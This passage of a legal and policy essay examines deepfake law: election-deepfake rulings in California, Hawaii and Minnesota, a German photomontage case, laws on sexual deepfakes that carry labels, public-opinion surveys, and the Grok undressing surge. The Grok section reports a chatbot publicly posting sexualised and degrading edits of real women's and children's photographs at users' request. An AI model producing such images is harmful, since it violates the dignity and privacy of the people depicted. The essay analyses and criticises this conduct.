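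Satirists could avoid liability by adding a notice that the media had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". At the minimum size the law required, the notice would have filled the whole screen on many of the plaintiffs' videos.

AB 2655 placed duties on large online platforms rather than speakers. The platforms would have had to block deceptive depictions of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm the candidates' reputations or chances of winning, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains.

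### Why the court struck them down

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. He accepted that political deepfakes can mislead voters and that California had a compelling interest in preventing this. The legislature had cited, among other examples, robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice that sounded like Biden's urged people not to vote. But because AB 2839 restricted political speech based on its content, the state also had to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

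Mendez thought several alternatives might work. The state could prohibit only lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or allow only candidates who were actually harmed to sue, as defamation law does. It could also rely on fact-checking, including notes that users attach to posts on X. He also pointed out that people whose reputations suffer from a fake can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy.

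That last argument is the weakest, because the dignitary torts compensate the person depicted. A New Hampshire voter who stayed home after hearing the fake Biden robocall has no claim under them. A narrow ban on lies about voting would deal with the robocalls much better.

Mendez also considered the law viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. An invented video of a candidate rescuing a child from a river could mislead voters just as badly.

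He also found the law too vague, partly because nobody can say in advance what will harm a candidate's chances. His example was a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and alienate everyone else. The state also struggled to say whether the law covered its own central example, the Harris video. It first argued that a voter could have taken the video for real, and later that satire falls outside the law because it does not purport to be an authentic record. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position.

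Mendez decided that the law covered satire, because ordinary people had mistaken videos by Kohls and by another plaintiff, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, for authentic ones. The outcome therefore depended on the label rule. He held that the mandatory label drowned out the plaintiffs' message and wrote that it "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but he rejected that too. A rule that required labels only on satire would leave non-humorous fakes, including those meant to deceive, unlabeled.

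In a separate final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected AB 2655 for a different reason, holding that Section 230 overrides it. That federal statute generally prevents courts from treating online services as the publishers of what their users post. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X Corp., had argued that AB 2655 treated online services that way. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed briefs in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in early 2026. The plaintiffs' brief concerns AB 2655. The order on AB 2839 bars California from enforcing that law against the plaintiffs, but not against others.

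### The same video in another court

Judges elsewhere have mostly agreed with Mendez. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), ruled against a law that prohibited distributing deceptive election media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. The state's lawyers argued that satire by definition cannot deceive a reasonable viewer. The court answered that readers had mistaken The Babylon Bee's stories for news and fact-checkers had checked them. In September a federal judge in Montana found that a law requiring disclaimers on negative AI-generated political ads probably violates the First Amendment, and she blocked its enforcement against one former legislator and his political action committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

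Minnesota's law has survived so far. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Franson had waited too long to ask, 16 months according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges thought that the law did not apply to Kohls's video because he had labelled it a parody, so he was not at risk of prosecution and had no standing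 to sue.

The decision therefore does not establish that the law complies with the First Amendment. That question also remains open in a separate suit by X Corp., where the trial judge has rejected only the Section 230 claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

Kohls's lawyers asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In their petition (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026), they object that the word "parody" appears only in the post's title and not in the video, while the statute's only test is how realistic the video is. They have a point that the video might therefore count as a criminal deepfake. Mendez considered whether people might take the video for real and found that some had, while the Eighth Circuit considered the video together with its title. Both answers can be right, because a clip can lose its title whenever somebody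 downloads and reposts it.

### How a label prevents deception

A deepfake that seems to be a recording can lead people to conclude that the event took place, and then to think less of the candidate or vote differently. A label prevents the false conclusion. People who know that Harris never spoke the words have no reason to hold them against her, so the harm that the California laws targeted does not occur.

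For a label to prevent a false belief, viewers have to notice and understand it before they form the belief, and it has to stay with the clip. A word in a title is easily separated from the clip. Text burned into the picture is harder to remove, although people can crop it out. A spoken notice at the start of an audio clip is lost if someone shares only the middle.

Obvious absurdity breaks the chain at the same point. Few people expect a candidate to describe herself as a diversity hire in her own advertisement, so most listeners will infer that someone else wrote the script. Unlike a label, the absurdity can't be cropped out of the clip. But whether a clip seems absurd depends on what the audience already believes. According to The Babylon Bee's evidence in the Hawaii case, some of its satirical headlines later became real ones. People who already think a candidate is a fool will also find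 a foolish quotation easier to believe, and political satire is often addressed to them.

Correcting a deepfake after it has been published is less reliable. California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. In the Hawaii case, the plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and that fact-checking by crowds of users reduces its spread. Both experts could be right, but a deepfake that appears the night before the vote leaves the candidate little time to correct it.

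### What a compulsory label costs

Much satire works by imitation. The audience takes the first few seconds as real, then notices that something is wrong and enjoys the discovery. A disclaimer at the start removes that pleasure and may also weaken the criticism, which depends on how closely the parody resembles its target.

The Hawaii law shows how burdensome a labeling requirement can be. It required a video's label to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, and an altered recording also had to cite its original source. Dawn O'Brien, who sued with The Babylon Bee, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The law would have required her to add a disclaimer in letters as large as those on the sign, and she said she would rather not post the picture than add one.

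Even so, "kill the joke" is too strong as a general claim about labels. Kohls labelled his own video, and *Hustler* printed a disclaimer that didn't spoil the joke for its readers. YouTube displays the notice "altered or synthetic content" with the Harris clip, and the notice hasn't changed how funny the clip is. These laws, by contrast, made labels compulsory, prescribed their wording and required a size that competed with the content. A company that attaches a small notice to everything its video generator produces would burden speakers much less, though the notice would still spoil some deadpan jokes.

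### A face stretched by five per cent

In Germany, satire can be obvious as a whole and still deceive in one detail. In 2000 the business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* illustrated an article on Deutsche Telekom's troubles with a photomontage of the company's chairman, Ron Sommer. The court did not name the two parties, but DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005) identifies them. The montage put a photograph of Sommer's head on the body of another man in a business suit, who sat looking unconcerned on a huge, crumbling letter T in the company's magenta.

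Sommer complained that the magazine had made his face longer, paler and fleshier around the cheeks and chin. He also said it had set his head too low on the shoulders, so that his neck looked short and thick. He did not object to the T. The publisher admitted only that it had stretched the head by about 5 per cent for technical reasons. Two lower courts prohibited the picture, but the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reversed them because it thought courts should judge a satirical image as a whole. Readers could see that this one was a montage, so nobody would expect a realistic portrait.

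The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that ruling in February 2005 (BVerfG 2005). The judges agreed that the magazine was entitled to its satirical message about Sommer's complacency. But they held that readers would also take the photograph as factual information about his face, because people assume that a photograph shows what someone really looks like. Viewers can see that a drawn caricature distorts someone's features. The absurd giant T gave no such clue about Sommer's face, so readers could understand the joke and still come away with a false belief about his appearance. The judges reasoned that free speech does not protect false information of this kind, because it cannot help anyone form an accurate opinion.

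The wrong here is to Sommer, not to the readers. The court based it on the general right of personality, which rests on the Basic Law's guarantees of both personal freedom and human dignity. According to the English abstract of the decision (Federal Constitutional Court, 2005), a manipulation that viewers cannot recognise affects that right whatever the maker's intent and whether or not it flatters the person. American false light law would not go so far, because it requires the portrayal to be highly offensive, and a slightly fuller chin hardly meets that standard. But the German judges did not give Sommer general control over his image, since they said that people have no right to be seen only as they would like to see themselves.

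The victory was not final. The judges sent the case back because the lower courts had not established how much the magazine had altered the face or whether readers could have noticed. Their account of what photographs imply is persuasive, but it is harder to see why a 5 per cent stretch should count as a serious injury. The judges left open the possibility that the changes were too trivial to matter.

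The reasoning is awkward for image generators, which usually approximate a face instead of copying a photograph exactly. A generated picture of Sommer on the T would probably get his chin slightly wrong, and labeling it "satire" would not help, because readers already knew that it was satire. The label would have to state that the face was artificial. In the Harris video, by contrast, the voice clone, if accurate, could mislead listeners only about whether Harris had said the words.

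### Would a viewer take it for a recording?

These cases suggest basing refusal on whether an ordinary viewer would take the depiction for a recording of a real event. Legislators already use versions of this test. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) cites Washington State's election law, which restricts synthetic media only if a reasonable person would believe that the depicted speech or action was real.

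The criterion has a clear advantage over outrageousness, the standard that Rehnquist rejected, because whether people believe a clip is a question of fact. A company could show samples to a few hundred people and ask them what they think happened, and their taste in humour would affect the result much less than the jury's did in Falwell's case. The criterion also avoids the hardest part of AB 2839, because a model does not need to predict whether a fake will help or hurt a campaign.

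A voice clone of Biden telling people to stay at home on election day clearly fails the test, since it contains no joke, absurdity or notice. The naked president in *South Park* clearly passes. So does the Telekom montage, because nobody thought that Sommer had climbed onto a giant letter. The criterion is narrower than the German rule, which also covers a false impression of how someone looks. That limit seems reasonable, because a model that refused to make any image with an undisclosed inaccuracy in a face could produce almost no realistic satire.

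The Harris video is hard to judge because the answer depends on what the viewer sees. A video generator produces the file but doesn't control the title. If the company judges the file alone, it will refuse some jokes that a title would have made harmless. If it relies on the user's promise to add a label, anyone who intends to deceive can make the same promise. It would be better for the company to have the generator put a visible or spoken notice in the file, and to judge the file with the notice included. The company would then need to refuse only when many people would probably miss the notice or someone could easily remove it, as with a ten-second voice clip made for a robocall.

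This solution works because deception is the only wrong the criterion measures. A labelled video of Harris reading a dull speech would pass, and so would a labelled video of her having sex.

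## Sexual deepfakes that carry a label saying they are fake

Many people who wouldn't mind a deepfake of a dull speech would object to a sexual deepfake, even if it were labelled as fake. American legislators have largely agreed with them. If they are right, the objection can't rest on deception, because viewers who read the label know that the event never happened. Labelled sexual deepfakes are therefore the clearest test of whether dignitary harm is separate from falsehood or only tends to accompany it.

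### Laws that disregard the label

Section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code lets people sue someone who intentionally shares sexually explicit material that was digitally altered, without their consent, to make them appear to perform in it. The statute expressly rules out the defence that a disclaimer said the person did not authorise the material or take part in it. It exempts work of political or newsworthy value, but material is not newsworthy just because the person shown is famous.

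The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is less clear. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, which the Act calls "digital forgeries". When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. Psychological harm counts, so they don't have to show that anyone thought less of the victim. Recording Law, a legal reference site, puts the maximum sentence at two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

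It is uncertain whether the Act covers labelled deepfakes, because a digital forgery must be an image that a reasonable person, viewing all of it, would find indistinguishable from an authentic one. Suppose someone posts a photorealistic sex video of an actress with the words "AI-generated" across the bottom of every frame. If viewing all of it includes reading the label, a reasonable person can easily tell the video from a recording, and publishing it is not a crime under the Act. The label makes no difference if the test concerns only how the face and body look. The Act's purpose supports this second reading, since otherwise anyone could avoid prosecution by adding a caption. But American courts traditionally resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, so a defendant who had labelled the video would have a serious argument.

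In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, Sobel (2026) finds the same confusion in many of these laws. Legislators wrote about "forgeries", "false" images and media "indistinguishable" from recordings, as if they were regulating statements of fact. Yet the typical law also covers pictures that reasonable people can easily tell from recordings. Jacob Noti-Victor wrote in a July 2025 review for Jotwell that at least 26 states penalise making or sharing sexual deepfakes. Sobel surveyed the laws and found that they usually require a photorealistic depiction of an identifiable person and prohibit distributing it. They usually don't require intent to deceive or harm, and they don't excuse a distributor who adds a disclaimer.

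### A claim that the label defeats

Sobel tries to identify the wrong these laws address and first rules out defamation, because a disclaimer can generally defeat the claim. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine* (1983), a Florida court considered a doctored photograph that showed the plaintiff making an obscene gesture. The judges agreed that the picture alone would have suggested he had posed for it, but his claim failed because the caption revealed the doctoring.

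*Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* (Ross 2026) shows that a defamation claim is much stronger when a deepfake has no label. A convincing deepfake conveys to viewers that a woman performed certain sex acts and took part in making pornography. The person who made it knows that neither is true, which satisfies even the actual malice standard for public figures. Ross accepts that a label may defeat the claim, but points out that a friend who receives a labelled video and posts it without the label may be liable, because the friend has turned an admitted fiction into an assertion of fact.

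George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, would allow defamation claims even over labelled videos. On this view, a label tells viewers only how the video was made, while the realistic images still convey a message about the woman's sex life that she cannot disown. This stretches the idea of a statement of fact too far. Viewers who know that a computer invented the scene have learned nothing, true or false, about what the woman does in private. The jury in *Hustler* similarly found that readers could not reasonably take the parody about Falwell and the outhouse as a statement of fact about him.

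George's argument is stronger for reputation, because people may think less of a woman even when they know that the video is fake. Ross notes that employers may avoid job applicants who appear in sexual deepfakes even after learning that the images are not real. This has some experimental support. The psychologist Daniel Wegner found that the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" hurt Jeanie's reputation about as much as a sentence saying that she did. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, cites this result and comments that defamation law has no solution for such cases. Wegner tested sentences, not pictures, so we can only guess how large the effect would be for a labelled video. But if the effect exists, a label can correct a false belief and still leave some harm to reputation.

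A victim who sues for defamation must also make the uncomfortable argument that appearing in pornography lowers a woman in her community's eyes. Some judges consider whether the community *should* think less of the plaintiff, and have rejected claims by people falsely described as gay because the judges did not want to endorse the prejudice. Ross warns that the same reasoning could leave victims of deepfakes without a remedy for real losses. A woman who complains of degradation avoids this problem because she does not need to claim that sex is shameful, only that using her likeness in this way without her consent treats her with contempt.

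### Private, though invented

Privacy seems closer to what victims complain about, but the American privacy torts fit little better, because a labelled deepfake neither reveals a true fact nor creates a false impression. English law is more accommodating because its privacy tort, misuse of private information, depends on whether information is private, not on whether it is true. Keren-Paz defends this rule with an analogy from genetics. If a gene is private, so is every variant of it, and if a woman's naked body is a private subject, so is every picture of it, accurate or not. A rule that protected only true information would also force victims to argue in court about how closely the picture resembled them, which is the subject they want strangers to leave alone. The American scholar Melville Nimmer made a related point in 1968, when he wrote that the humiliation of a young woman whose face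 someone puts on another person's nude body "would have nothing to do with truth or falsity".

Keren-Paz provisionally extends the argument to what he calls "known fakes", sexual images that a reasonable viewer knows are not real, but admits he is uncertain. The main English precedent against this view is *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995). The makers of a pornographic computer game had put the faces of television actors on other people's bodies, and a newspaper printed the pictures with an article that criticised the game and made clear that the actors had not taken part. The actors sued for libel and lost, because the court refused to consider readers who looked at the pictures and skipped the text. Keren-Paz answers that nobody asked the judges whether publishing the pictures was a wrong other than libel, and that English privacy law has expanded since then.

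Keren-Paz tests the theory on a Facebook leaflet that advertised a rock concert in Israel in 2015. It showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that somewhat resembled a swastika. He considers the armband vile but fair, because people can honestly believe that her politics are fascist. He objects to the undressing because it used her sex to humiliate her and was unrelated to anything she had said or done. But he would allow a satirist to show Trump naked, because he regards Trump's sexual conduct as a legitimate target.

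This is a sensible way to treat satire, but it relies more on relevance than on privacy. The genetic analogy is also too broad. It would treat an openly invented bedroom scene in a novel about a living politician as private information, although the scene reveals nothing about the politician's sex life. Keren-Paz also gives practical reasons for preferring privacy claims. English claimants can get injunctions more easily than in defamation, and they have longer to sue. Those are good reasons for an English lawyer to plead privacy, but they don't show that a known fake invades the person's privacy.

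### Punishing a picture for being outrageous

Sobel argues that the statutes combine parts of two torts. They redress the same injury as appropriation, but only when the use is highly offensive, a limit that comes from false light. They cover pornography that manipulates someone's realistic likeness but not pornography that only mentions a name. This is close to the right of dignity that Post and Rothman proposed. Legislators seem to have enacted a narrow version of that right while describing it as a ban on forgery.

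Sobel next distinguishes recording an event from depicting one, a distinction he borrows from semiotics, the study of how signs convey meaning. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished an index, which points to something in the world, from an icon, which only resembles something. A photograph is an index because light from the scene produced it. A drawing is an icon, and Sobel argues that a deepfake is one too. Leaking a genuine sex tape exposes something that happened in private, but posting a deepfake does not, so the reasons for banning the tape don't automatically justify banning the deepfake. The distinction isn't absolute, since many deepfakes start from a real photograph of the person's face. But that photograph records nothing sexual, and the person had often already posted it.

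If a labelled deepfake only depicts a real, identifiable person, it resembles a written sexual fantasy about them. Both can be offensive, and neither is presented as a record of real events. American courts generally refuse to let the state punish such writing, however disturbing. Noti-Victor gives the example of the "cannibal cop", a New York police officer who wrote online about kidnapping and eating women he knew. Sobel asks how the picture differs from the writing.

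The most plausible reason to treat a labeled deepfake differently from a written story is its realism. Readers of a story have to imagine the scene, while a realistic video shows it, even when it is labeled as fake. Noti-Victor suggests that this may make the harm serious enough for a categorical ban, and notes that courts seem to have accepted bans on "morphed" images, which turn pictures of real children into sexual ones. But anyone who gives this reason accepts Sobel's main point, because they are then objecting to the picture itself and not to any claim it conveys.

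Laws against sexual deepfakes that are labeled as fake raise a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court refused in *Hustler* and *Snyder* to let juries punish speech on public matters for being outrageous, and Sobel argues that the deepfake statutes forbid expression for that same reason. Other laws have done so too, by prohibiting flag burning or uses of a trademark that tarnish it. According to Sobel, courts reviewing such bans tend to avoid the problem by treating a fictional depiction as though it were a record of fact. They will find that harder with deepfakes, and will have to decide openly how far a state may ban outrageous images. Sobel thinks legislators were right to target these images, because they do harm whether or not anyone believes them, but wants states to defend the laws openly as bans on outrageous images.

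Sobel is convincing about what the laws do, but the laws may be safer than the comparison with *Hustler* suggests. Rehnquist worried that jurors' tastes would decide verdicts, but jurors don't need to rely on taste to decide whether a picture is realistic, shows an identifiable woman having sex and lacks her consent. The legislature has already judged one narrow class of pictures offensive. This deals with the danger of arbitrary verdicts, though the state is still suppressing expression because people find it offensive.

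### How people judge labelled deepfakes

Sobel and Keren-Paz both assume that a label leaves most of the harm in place. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) reports three studies of public opinion on this question. In the main study, a representative sample of American adults judged deepfakes that varied in whether they were pornographic and whether they were labelled as fictional. Respondents considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for making them. Labelling these videos did not make them seem less wrongful.

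By contrast, respondents thought other deepfakes were substantially less wrongful if they carried a label, or if they showed something less damaging than, for example, illegal drug use. Labels get lost when people repost videos, but that can't explain the difference, because a label on a video of someone taking drugs is just as easy to lose and still made the video seem less wrongful. Something about sexual content must explain why the label didn't work for sexual deepfakes.

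The study does not prove that dignity is the explanation. Ross reports that respondents also expected a sexual deepfake to damage its subject's reputation and job prospects, and they may have thought this would happen even if everyone knew the video was fake. Wegner's finding about Jeanie makes that belief reasonable. So the evidence shows fairly well that the wrong doesn't depend on deception, but it is weaker at showing that the wrong doesn't depend on lost reputation.

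In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing genuine intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. They did not blame the makers any less because the event was fictional. Kugler and Pace conclude that the First Amendment should treat bans on sexual deepfakes the same way as bans on sharing genuine intimate images, and that other deepfakes can probably be left to defamation law. Their constitutional conclusion about bans is less well supported than their survey findings, because the First Amendment exists partly to protect expression that most people find outrageous.

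The same data are better evidence for Post's theory of civility rules, which needs proof that a rule exists and that people broadly agree on it. Kugler and Pace supply some of that proof for a rule that applies whether or not a deepfake is labeled as fake.

In a British survey by the research firm Crest Advisory in April 2025, 92 per cent of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but most thought that other crimes, such as phone theft, do more harm. The firm's review of the evidence found that victims can suffer psychological effects similar to many of those caused by sexual assault, so the public may be underestimating the harm.

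*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia that varied the gender and race of the person depicted. In all three countries, participants thought that women suffered more harm than men, both when someone made the image and when someone shared it. The experiment did not vary labels, so it does not replicate the most important result from 2021. That result seems to rest on a single research project, from a time when far fewer people had seen a convincing deepfake.

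Victims' accounts can fill some of the gap, but they rarely isolate the effect of a label. In April 2018 someone circulated a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who had been campaigning over the rape and murder of a child, and people shared it tens of thousands of times. Ayyub could tell that the body wasn't hers, but she was in hospital soon afterwards with anxiety and heart palpitations, and she later said that she had begun to censor herself. Keren-Paz cites her case as evidence that deepfakes do harm even when they are known to be fake. It does show that a victim can be harmed by a video she knows is fake. But neither Keren-Paz nor George mentions a label on the video, and some of the strangers who wrote to ask what she charged for sex may have believed it was real.

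### Pictures that nobody else sees

If the wrong lies in how the picture treats its subject, the wrong might be complete as soon as someone makes the picture, even if nobody else ever sees it. Most statutes punish only distribution, but some legislatures have also banned creating the images. In August 2025, Michigan made it illegal to create AI-generated sexual images of people without their written consent (Cole, 2025, *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*). Crest Advisory reports that Britain's Parliament passed a law in June of that year making it an offence to create such images.

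*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed evidence on how people compare making with sharing. The researchers surveyed 315 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each respondent read three of 18 short scenarios in which someone used AI to make a video of the respondent without their knowledge. The scenarios varied in who made the video (a stranger or an intimate partner), what it showed the respondent doing (having sex, playing a sport or saying something) and its purpose (to harm the respondent, to entertain or to give the maker sexual pleasure).

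Respondents rated how acceptable it would be to make the video, share it in private, share it in public, pass it on or search for it. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that respondents tended to rate the act less favourably than making the video.

| Act | Share calling it unacceptable (median across the scenarios) | Odds ratio, compared with making the video |
|---|---|---|
| Making the video | 89.5% | – |
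| Sharing it privately | 94.4% | 0.47 |
| Sharing it publicly | 94.4% | 0.26 |
| Passing it on publicly | 94.2% | 0.42 |
| Searching for it | 52.8% | 5.43 |

Respondents thought sharing the video was worse than making it, but they disapproved of both. Their tolerance for searching is odd, since people who search for such videos create the demand for them. Perhaps respondents thought the damage had already occurred by the time someone searched.

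Sexual content made a large difference. Even in the mildest sexual scenario, in which a partner made the video for sexual pleasure, 82 per cent called making it unacceptable, compared with 32 per cent for a partner who made a sports video for entertainment. Brigham and colleagues also asked about genuine intimate pictures that a couple make consensually. Of 154 people who had read a scenario about a partner making a fake sex video, 116 found the genuine, consensual kind totally acceptable. None of them found the fake totally acceptable. They evidently did not object to sexual pictures as such, and lack of consent was the most common reason respondents across the survey gave for calling a video unacceptable.

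Some respondents described a dignitary injury in their written answers. One called a stranger's fake sex video "a violation of my body", and another wrote that "my body and how it looks belongs to me". A few disagreed. One did not mind a partner making such a video as long as the partner did not share it. Another disliked the idea of a stranger making one but said nobody could stop people from fantasising, writing their fantasies down or drawing them, which is roughly Sobel's comparison.

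The maker's motive also affected respondents' views. They were more willing to accept making a video for sexual pleasure than making one to cause harm, but motive made no difference to their views on sharing. Many people seem to regard private desire as a partial excuse for making the video, but not for showing it to others. According to PsyPost, a team led by Dean Fido ran two studies in the United Kingdom, the second with 364 participants. Brigham and colleagues report a similar pattern in Fido's research, where participants judged making a deepfake for one's own gratification less harmful and less criminal than sharing it.

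Surveys like these can establish only a limited amount about secret pictures. Brigham and colleagues told respondents to assume that they did not know about the video, but people have to imagine a video of themselves to rate it, so they may be reporting how they would feel on finding out.

Keren-Paz thinks the harm comes from finding out, and he opposes liability for people who make sexual fakes purely for their own use. A voyeur or a hacker crosses a physical boundary to see someone's body, but a person who makes a fake at home does not clearly cross one. In his view, the picture gives outward form to a fantasy, and the law should stay out of fantasies because they are among the most private things people have. He thinks nobody can reasonably expect to be absent from other people's fantasies, and that the wrong begins when the maker tells the subject or someone else.

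Keren-Paz adds two qualifications that narrow the exemption considerably. If the picture gets out, its maker should be liable, even if the leak was an accident or someone else's doing. He compares this to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the English case that made landowners liable for dangerous things that escape from their land. He also sees a good case for liability if the subject merely learns that the picture exists. This happened to high school girls in New Jersey in 2023, when they heard that boys were passing around AI-made nude images of them. Ross writes that the girls had never seen the images, but still described a violation and wondered when the pictures would surface.

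The second qualification is hard to justify. If making the picture wrongs nobody, it is hard to see why the maker should be in the wrong once the subject discovers it. Keren-Paz says that a person assaulted while unconscious has been wronged without knowing it, so the subject's ignorance can't make the private picture innocent. His argument depends on the claim that making a picture crosses no boundary. People who feel that their appearance belongs to them will reject that claim, and the surveys don't show that they are mistaken.

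McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) would make creating a sexual deepfake a crime even if the victim never learns of it and nobody distributes the image. They argue that leaving creation unpunished risks making non-consensual sexual activity seem normal, that criminal law can change attitudes by declaring conduct wrong, and that a ban would put pressure on platforms to detect sexual deepfakes. These arguments are mostly about what a law would achieve, so they could justify banning private creation even if the private picture wrongs nobody, much as a state may ban possessing things that are dangerous only when used.

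Keren-Paz's case is strongest when applied to pencil drawings. A private drawing is hard to mistake for a photograph and takes some effort to copy and circulate. A generated video looks like a recording, its owner can send it to a thousand people in a few seconds, and any label on it may soon be removed. His comparison with dangerous things that escape fits such a video well.

An AI company also differs from the person with the fantasy because it would be making the picture for someone else and has no sexual fantasy of its own to protect. If it declines, users can still imagine, write or draw whatever they like. The company doesn't have to settle whether a secret picture wrongs its subject, because it cannot tell at the time of the request whether the result will stay on one phone or reach the subject's colleagues.

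## Grok's edits of clothed photographs: where sexual degradation begins

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built into its social network, X, answers publicly in the threads where users tag it. xAI therefore couldn't say that it didn't know where Grok's pictures would go, as a company that gives a picture to one user can. In December 2025 xAI released an image-editing feature and opened image generation to all X users, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). By the end of the month, users were replying to photographs of clothed women with requests to put them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses, and Grok was posting the results underneath.

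*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how Grok shortened the process of making and sharing a sexual deepfake. This used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere. On X, the photograph was already there, and generating the picture also published it. A woman from South Carolina, now suing under a pseudonym, says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2, 2026, and found the next day that Grok had made a sexualised version and posted it publicly.

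### Counting the pictures

Several researchers tried to measure the surge while it was happening. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, covered the first week. *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported a one-day count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *The New York Times*, 2026) reported two estimates for the peak, one by the newspaper itself and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation.

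| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | An AI model classified 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of the images Grok's account posted | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
| *The New York Times* | December 31 to January 8 | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, with some manual checks | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were probably sexualised images of women |
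| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | An AI tool classified a random sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children |

Grok made only 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and interest rose sharply. The two totals for the peak differ partly because the Center also counted men and children.

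None of these figures is a count of victims. The Center classed any picture of someone in swimwear as sexualised, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center didn't look at the prompts. Its total therefore mixes edits of real photographs with pictures of invented people, and presumably includes pictures of some users who wanted to see themselves in a bikini, as Musk did. Bouchaud found that about 95 per cent of posts that mentioned Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. But that figure covers every kind of request to Grok, including ordinary questions, so it only suggests that most of the edits were of other people.

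The counts also miss degradation that wasn't sexual. In a thread under one teenager's post, Bouchaud found users asking Grok to put her in an SS uniform and to turn her into an "obese orc with Down syndrome", and Grok did both.

### What xAI prohibited, and when

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect that January, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. It didn't mention undressing people. It also told users not to violate anyone's privacy or right of publicity, but only as an example of complying with the law, so the scope of that rule depended on torts that fit deepfakes badly. On an ordinary reading, a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't pornographic, and most of what users were asking for in late December would have passed.

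On January 8 xAI limited image generation on X to paying users. That greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make the same kind. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on January 14 xAI announced a block on "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", which applied to subscribers too.

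AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 per cent by January 13 and 14. The block was announced only on January 14, so earlier changes probably explain much of the fall. Grok's own website and app, which the new restrictions didn't cover, still produced far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok on X now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

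Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexualised images of real people between February 19 and March 27, after the restrictions. An AI model screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image and flagged 2,643 in which it seemed to have met a request for such imagery. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases, about 3 per cent of the conversations screened. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so suspending a few accounts might have helped as much as a better filter. The study has no comparable figures from before January, so it can't show how much the restrictions achieved.

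The written rule eventually changed too. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, though the current policy calls the company SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and otherwise altering their likenesses to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". The same list prohibits portraying people in a defamatory manner or in a false light, wording that copies the names of two dignitary torts almost exactly.

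### Why nudity is the wrong threshold

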